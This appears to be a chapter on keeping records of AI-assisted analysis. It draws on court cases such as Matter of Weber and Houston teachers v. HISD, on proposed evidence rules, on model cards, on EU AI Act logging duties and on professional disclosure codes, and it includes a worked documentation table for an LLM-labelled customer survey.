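Courts, regulators and patients' families often question an analyst's work years after she delivers it, when she may have forgotten what she typed and the supplier may have replaced the model. How well she can answer then depends on the records she kept.

### *Matter of Weber*

In October 2024 a New York court criticised an expert witness who had kept hardly any records. Owen Weber, the beneficiary of a trust, claimed that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold the trust's house in the Bahamas years earlier. His damages expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 from a sale in 2004 would have earned in a Vanguard fund. He then checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on an LLM. The judge, Jonathan Schopf, wrote in *Matter of Weber* (2024) that Ranson could not recall what he had asked Copilot, say what sources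 it had relied on, or explain how it arrives at an output.

Schopf asked Copilot a question about the same investment on three court computers. He got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000, and wrote that any variation at all called Copilot's reliability into question. He also asked Copilot whether it was reliable, and noted its advice to have experts verify its answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that the evidence should then go through a *Frye* hearing, in which a New York court decides whether people in the relevant field generally accept a method.

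Schopf's decision did not depend on Copilot, because he had already found that the aunt breached no duty and had other reasons to reject Ranson's damages figures. The figures covered a period that began more than three years before the trust owned the house, and they left out the $485,000 the trust received when it finally sold the house.

The variation is also weaker evidence than Schopf suggested. The three answers differ by about 0.3%, and an LLM's output can vary for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. Identical answers would not have shown that the figure was right. All three answers imply that the fund grew by a little over 8.6% a year, which anyone could compare with its published returns. If the fund grew more slowly, all three are too high.

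### What a transcript would have fixed

Some of Ranson's problems arose because he did not save his conversation with Copilot. Without a record, even an expert on LLMs could not have recovered his question. If he had saved the conversation, the aunt's lawyers could have read the question, checked the dates in it, and seen whether it mentioned fund fees or taxes. Copilot often lists the web pages it has drawn on, so the record might also have shown its sources.

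Ranson also did not know that a chatbot can produce the digits of a sum by predicting likely text instead of doing the arithmetic, and a transcript would not have told him. If he had known, he would probably have used a spreadsheet. He had no evidence that the method worked, either. He insisted that his field generally accepts the use of AI in expert reports, but could not name a publication that confirmed this. Schopf contrasted this with *People v. Wakefield*, in which the New York courts accepted software for analysing DNA after experts had explained its formulas and pointed to peer-reviewed articles about it.

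In a blog post, *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, law professor Eric Goldman objected that none of this required a special rule for AI. An expert who calculates investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to disclose the spreadsheet so that the other side can check the assumptions and numbers. An expert who asks a chatbot should likewise disclose the queries. Goldman thought a general reminder to experts to "show their work" would have been enough. He also called the questions about Copilot's own reliability a parlor trick.

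Goldman is right that Ranson would have failed the ordinary duty, and a separate hearing whenever somebody uses AI to work out compound interest seems excessive. But a query, unlike a spreadsheet, does not contain the calculation, so the other side could repeat the query without learning which annual returns Copilot had used. An expert who relies on a chatbot's figure therefore has to do more to show her work, for example by redoing the calculation from the fund's published returns, in which case she hardly needs the chatbot.

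### The stalled Federal Rule of Evidence 707

The US federal courts have spent three years on a similar question. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to have a sufficient basis in fact and come from reliable methods. This already applies to any AI that an expert relies on, but it does not clearly apply to AI output offered without an expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) cites law professor Jeffrey Bellin's example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. In August 2025, the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply Rule 702's reliability requirements to AI output offered without an expert.

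The rule has not taken effect and may never do so. In May 2026 the committee recommended no action for the time being and revised its draft (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). At hearings in October, panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software (Baker Botts, *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes*, 2026). By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project (Overley, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, 2026). Bloomberg Law estimates that the rule could not take effect before mid-2029 even if the committee revives it (*Proposed FRE 707 Stalls*, 2026).

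The revised draft would ordinarily require a party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough, but the committee mostly sided with those who want an explanation. This is much the same dispute as whether practitioners must understand a model or only test it.

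Rule 707 would not have applied to Ranson even in federal court, because he was an expert and Rule 702 would have covered him. A statistician who testifies is in the same position, so the ordinary duty matters most to her. Courts have said little about what that duty requires, and Baker Botts notes that only a handful have addressed which of an expert's prompts can enter the record.

Ontario may go further. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal, awaiting approval in November, that would require parties to disclose the AI system they used, its training methods and their prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association replied, much as Goldman had, that courts can already interpret existing rules to cover such evidence. Anyone who uses a commercial LLM would probably also struggle to disclose its training methods, since suppliers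 rarely reveal them.

### Repeating, tracing and justifying

People keep records of AI outputs to repeat a run, to trace what influenced its output, or to justify relying on that output. Each purpose requires different information.

The hospital patient's readmission score fell from 0.45 to 0.20 because her "lives alone" field was blank. To reproduce that score, the hospital needs the same version of the model and her record as it was when the model scored her. If a clerk has since filled in the field, a new run will return 0.45, with no sign of the error. Hospitals that store only the current version of each record can lose the evidence unintentionally.

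Somebody tracing the influence of the blank field also has to know that the code treats a blank as "no". For an LLM, they may need the system prompt, any passages the software retrieved, and the results of any programs it ran.

To justify relying on the score, the hospital also needs the results of the statistician's tests, her reasons for the threshold, the alternatives she considered, and the name of whoever approved the model. These records should date from before the patient fell ill, because a committee will be suspicious if the reasons first appear in a memo written after the harm.

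A record can serve one purpose and fail at the others. The hospital might store every input and output for ten years and still not know why it chose its threshold, or it might have a thorough memo about the threshold but no way to find out what happened to this patient.

### Could another professional assess the work?

The US actuarial standard on modelling contains a good test of whether a record is adequate. In section 3.7, the Actuarial Standards Board asks actuaries who prepare documentation to write it so that another actuary qualified in the same practice area could assess whether the work is reasonable. They use professional judgment to decide how much to document, and the amount may vary with the work's complexity and purpose.

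The test starts weakly, because the actuary only "should consider" preparing and retaining documentation. Read literally, she could consider it, keep nothing and comply. But if she does keep records, the standard is rightly demanding, because the other actuary must be able to tell whether relying on the result was reasonable, and to disagree. The other actuary does not have to be able to reproduce the result, which may be impossible with a commercial LLM. A folder with 4,000 pages of unsorted logs would fail the test even if the logs were complete.

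A record written for someone "qualified in the same practice area" also needs less explanation. An actuary need not explain to another actuary what a reserve is, and a survey researcher need not explain random sampling to a colleague. An affected customer would need such terms explained, so the same decision may require a second, shorter account in plain language.

### Documents about a model

Much of what organisations call AI documentation describes a model, not any decision based on it. The best-known form is the *model card*, a short document in which developers state what they intend a model for, how they tested it, and how well it works for different groups of people. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the equivalent for data, the *datasheet*, in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018). It covers questions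 such as why and how the data were collected, from whom, and what is missing. A *technical file* is a longer set of documents on a system's design and testing that a developer prepares for regulators.

Practitioners need these documents. If developers state in a model card that they tested a model only on English text, an analyst working with comments that are one-third Portuguese knows what to check first. But every customer gets the same model card, so it doesn't include a particular hospital's reasons for phoning patients whose predicted probability is above 5%. An organisation can keep the model card for every product it buys and still be unable to account for how it used those products.

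A supplier may revise its model card, but the record of a decision should stay as it was at the time of the decision. An analyst who relied on a model card should therefore save the version she read, because a link may later lead to a different one.

### A record of one LLM-coded survey question

A full record of a small project can fit on two pages. Suppose the shop with the delivery complaints collected its comments by asking customers "What could we have done better?", and that it can renegotiate its courier contract if more than 15% of the answers complain about delivery. The analyst has an LLM label the answers, with the same method and error rates as in the earlier worked example.

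| Entry | What the record contains | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The share of answers that complain about delivery, to decide whether to renegotiate | Justify |
| Data | 10,000 answers received from 1 to 14 September 2026, after removing 212 blanks; a locked copy of the file | Repeat |
| Model | Supplier, dated version number and means of access | Repeat |
| Date of run | 22 September 2026, 14:10 to 15:25 | Repeat |
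| Instructions | The full prompt, including the rule that late or damaged parcels count and postage prices do not | Repeat, trace |
| Settings | Temperature 0; one answer per request; no web search; supplier's own instructions unknown | Repeat, trace |
| Raw output | Every label, beside the number of the answer it belongs to | Trace, justify |
| Second run | 90 of 10,000 labels changed; the share moved from 30.0% to 30.1% | Justify |
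| Sample checked | 500 answers, drawn at random after she had settled on the prompt; two colleagues labelled them without seeing the LLM's labels | Justify |
| Errors found | 40 false complaints and 10 missed ones; corrected share 24%, with an interval of 21% to 27% | Justify |
| Discarded attempts | Two earlier prompts, tried on 300 answers from last year; one counted postage prices, the other missed answers like "still waiting" | Justify |
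| Approval | Head of customer research, 25 September: "Approved for the contract decision only. The whole interval is above 15%." | Justify |

The analyst should record the model's dated version number because many suppliers also offer a general name that refers to whichever version is newest. She could use the same name in September and March and get two different models.

A reader needs to see the discarded prompts to judge whether the analyst chose her final prompt for its accuracy or for its result. Analysts will be most tempted to leave these out, because they can look like indecision. Here the analyst tried the prompts on last year's answers and dropped each one for reasons unrelated to the 15% limit. If a discarded prompt had put this year's share at 12%, below the limit, the courier's lawyers would certainly want to know.

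The approval connects the evidence to the decision and limits how people can use the labels. If the marketing department later wants to send an apology to every customer whom the LLM marked as complaining, the record shows that nobody approved that use. Based on the sample's error rates, the LLM marks 30% of all answers as complaints about delivery, and false complaints make up 8% of all answers, so more than a quarter of those customers would not have complained about delivery.

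Another survey researcher could assess this work without access to the LLM. She could read the 500 answers, count the errors and recalculate the 24%. She could also object that customers regard expensive postage as a delivery problem, and search the file to see how much counting it that way would change the result. A script can save most of the entries automatically, so the analyst has to write only the question, the discarded attempts and the reason for approval, which might take twenty minutes.

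### After the supplier retires the model

If the supplier withdraws the model in March, the analyst can no longer repeat the run, even with the exact prompt and settings. She also can't delete a phrase from an answer to see whether the label changes, which was her best way to trace a particular label. If she expects anyone to dispute individual labels, she should run these tests while the model is still available and save the results.

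The justification survives in full because it depends on the saved answers, the saved labels and the judgments of two people who read 500 of the answers, none of which the supplier can withdraw. This is a good reason to put more effort into the hand-labelled sample than into making every run repeatable, at least when somebody else owns the model. If the model is open, the shop can keep a copy and have both the sample and repeatable runs.

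A model's retirement causes more trouble if the shop asks the same question every year. If the share of answers the LLM labels as complaints falls from 30% to 26% in the year the shop changes models, customers may be happier, or the new model may be stricter about what counts as a complaint. The analyst can find out by running both models on the same answers before the old one is retired. If the old model labels 30% of them as complaints and the new one 26%, the change of model alone can explain the fall. If the old model is already gone, she can still label a fresh random sample each year, use it to correct that year's share, and compare the corrected shares.

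### Teachers who could not check their scores

Houston's school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their pupils' test results, and a teacher could lose her job over a low score. SAS treated its algorithms and software as trade secrets and would not reveal them to the teachers or even to the district. The teachers' union sued.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), federal judge Stephen Smith observed that a score could be wrong for many reasons, from data-entry mistakes to faulty code, and that a teacher had no way to make sure hers was right. The district had also told teachers that it could not promptly correct a mistake. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might change everybody else's score.

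Smith ruled that the teachers' claim to a fair procedure could go to trial but rejected their other constitutional claims. He did not order SAS to disclose its secrets. He wrote that if a public body makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the secrets intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

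This approach is attractive because it makes the organisation responsible for its choice of supplier. SAS could keep its method secret, but if it did, the district had to find another basis for dismissing people. A statistician reviewing a product can apply the same reasoning before anyone buys it.

The case also shows that publishing the method would not have been enough. A teacher could not have recalculated her score from the formula and her own records, because it depended on data about every other teacher's pupils. Giving her the other pupils' results would have raised privacy problems. A more practical record would have listed the pupils SAS attributed to her, with their actual and expected results. She could then have noticed a pupil who had left her class in October. An independent auditor, bound by a confidentiality agreement, could have rerun the whole analysis to look for faults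 in the code.

Smith's reasoning depends on the constitutional duties of a public employer, so a teacher at a private school could not have brought the same claim.

### Logs and technical files under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require records from private organisations too, if they develop or use a system that the Act classes as high-risk. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

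Under Articles 11 and 18, the developer must prepare technical documentation before putting a system on the market and keep it available for ten years afterwards. Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically while it runs, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. Developers and the organisations that use the system must keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise.

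Six months is too short a retention period for many disputes. In the case of CK, the Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract, an Austrian court ruled in 2019 and the European Court of Justice in 2025. The technical file would have outlasted the proceedings, but if the company had deleted its log after six months, nobody could have used it to find out which data produced her result. A sensible organisation would keep the log of a refusal for as long as the person can bring a claim.

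The Act is also fairly vague about what logs must contain. It sets minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition. Those logs must include the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Recording who verified the result would be useful for other systems too, because reviewers could then ask that person how they checked it.

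Logs and technical files mainly help people repeat and trace outputs. The Act has fewer requirements about the reasons for relying on a system, although public bodies and some companies, including lenders that use credit scores, must assess the effects on people's rights before first using one. Most everyday statistical work falls outside these duties. The shop's survey would not count as high-risk, so what its analyst discloses depends on her employer and her profession.

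### What professional bodies ask people to disclose

Survey researchers have the most relevant rule. Under the American Association for Public Opinion Research's 2021 code, they should disclose whether software or people coded the answers and, if software did, name it and specify the parameters or decision rules. The rule predates the common use of LLMs but fits them well, since the prompt is the nearest thing an LLM has to a decision rule.

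In guidance from 2024, the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, asks authors who use an LLM in a study to report the tool, its version, the dates they used it, the prompts in order, and any changes they made to the prompts after seeing the first outputs. Reporting those changes shows readers that the researchers discarded earlier attempts.

The American Statistical Association's Guidelines call for practitioners to distinguish planned from unplanned analyses and to disclose multiple comparisons. This should cover an analyst who tried three prompts or an agent that tried eleven subgroups. But the Guidelines do not mention prompts, so readers have to infer this, whereas JAMA gives its authors a list to follow.

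### Confidentiality, privacy and paperwork

Records have drawbacks, and the one suppliers raise most often is the loss of confidentiality. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that developers of AI tools for analysing evidence are reluctant to disclose methods that took years and a lot of money to build. A reliability hearing would probably require the tools' error rates, validation studies and the composition of their training data. Secrecy is easier to defend for the methods than for the error rates, which competitors cannot copy.

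The expense also falls unevenly. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a fear that Rule 707 would favour litigants who can afford technical experts. Similarly, a small charity cannot employ people to maintain records as a bank can.

Privacy can require an organisation to keep less. If a hospital logs every prompt that contains a psychiatric note, it creates a second copy of its most sensitive data, often in a system with weaker protection than the medical record. It could instead log the patient's number, the time and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that would almost certainly change if a single letter did. An investigator could later retrieve the note and use the hash to confirm that the LLM received that version. This works only if the hospital keeps earlier versions of its notes, because nobody can recover a text from its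 hash.

Disclosure can also discourage people from keeping records. An expert who expects her abandoned prompts to be read out in court has a reason to delete them or to experiment on a private account. Employers can reduce this temptation by saving prompts automatically and treating revisions as normal work. Some temptation will probably remain, particularly until courts settle which prompts the other side may see.

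The most common problem is probably paperwork that nobody reads. If a department runs 200 LLM jobs a month and spends twenty minutes documenting each, that takes 67 hours, or nearly two working weeks for one person. Most of those jobs will never matter to anyone. The actuarial standard helps by allowing for complexity and purpose. An analyst who has an LLM tidy her grammar needs no record, but one whose labels move $40 million in reserves needs every entry in the shop's table and more. Automatic logs take little effort, so a department can keep them for every job and write records only for decisions that somebody might dispute.

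A department can test its records by picking one at random each quarter and giving it to a colleague who had no part in the work. She gets an hour to decide whether the decision was reasonable and what would have changed it. If she has to phone the author, the record is missing something. Over time, the department can also delete fields that reviewers never look at.
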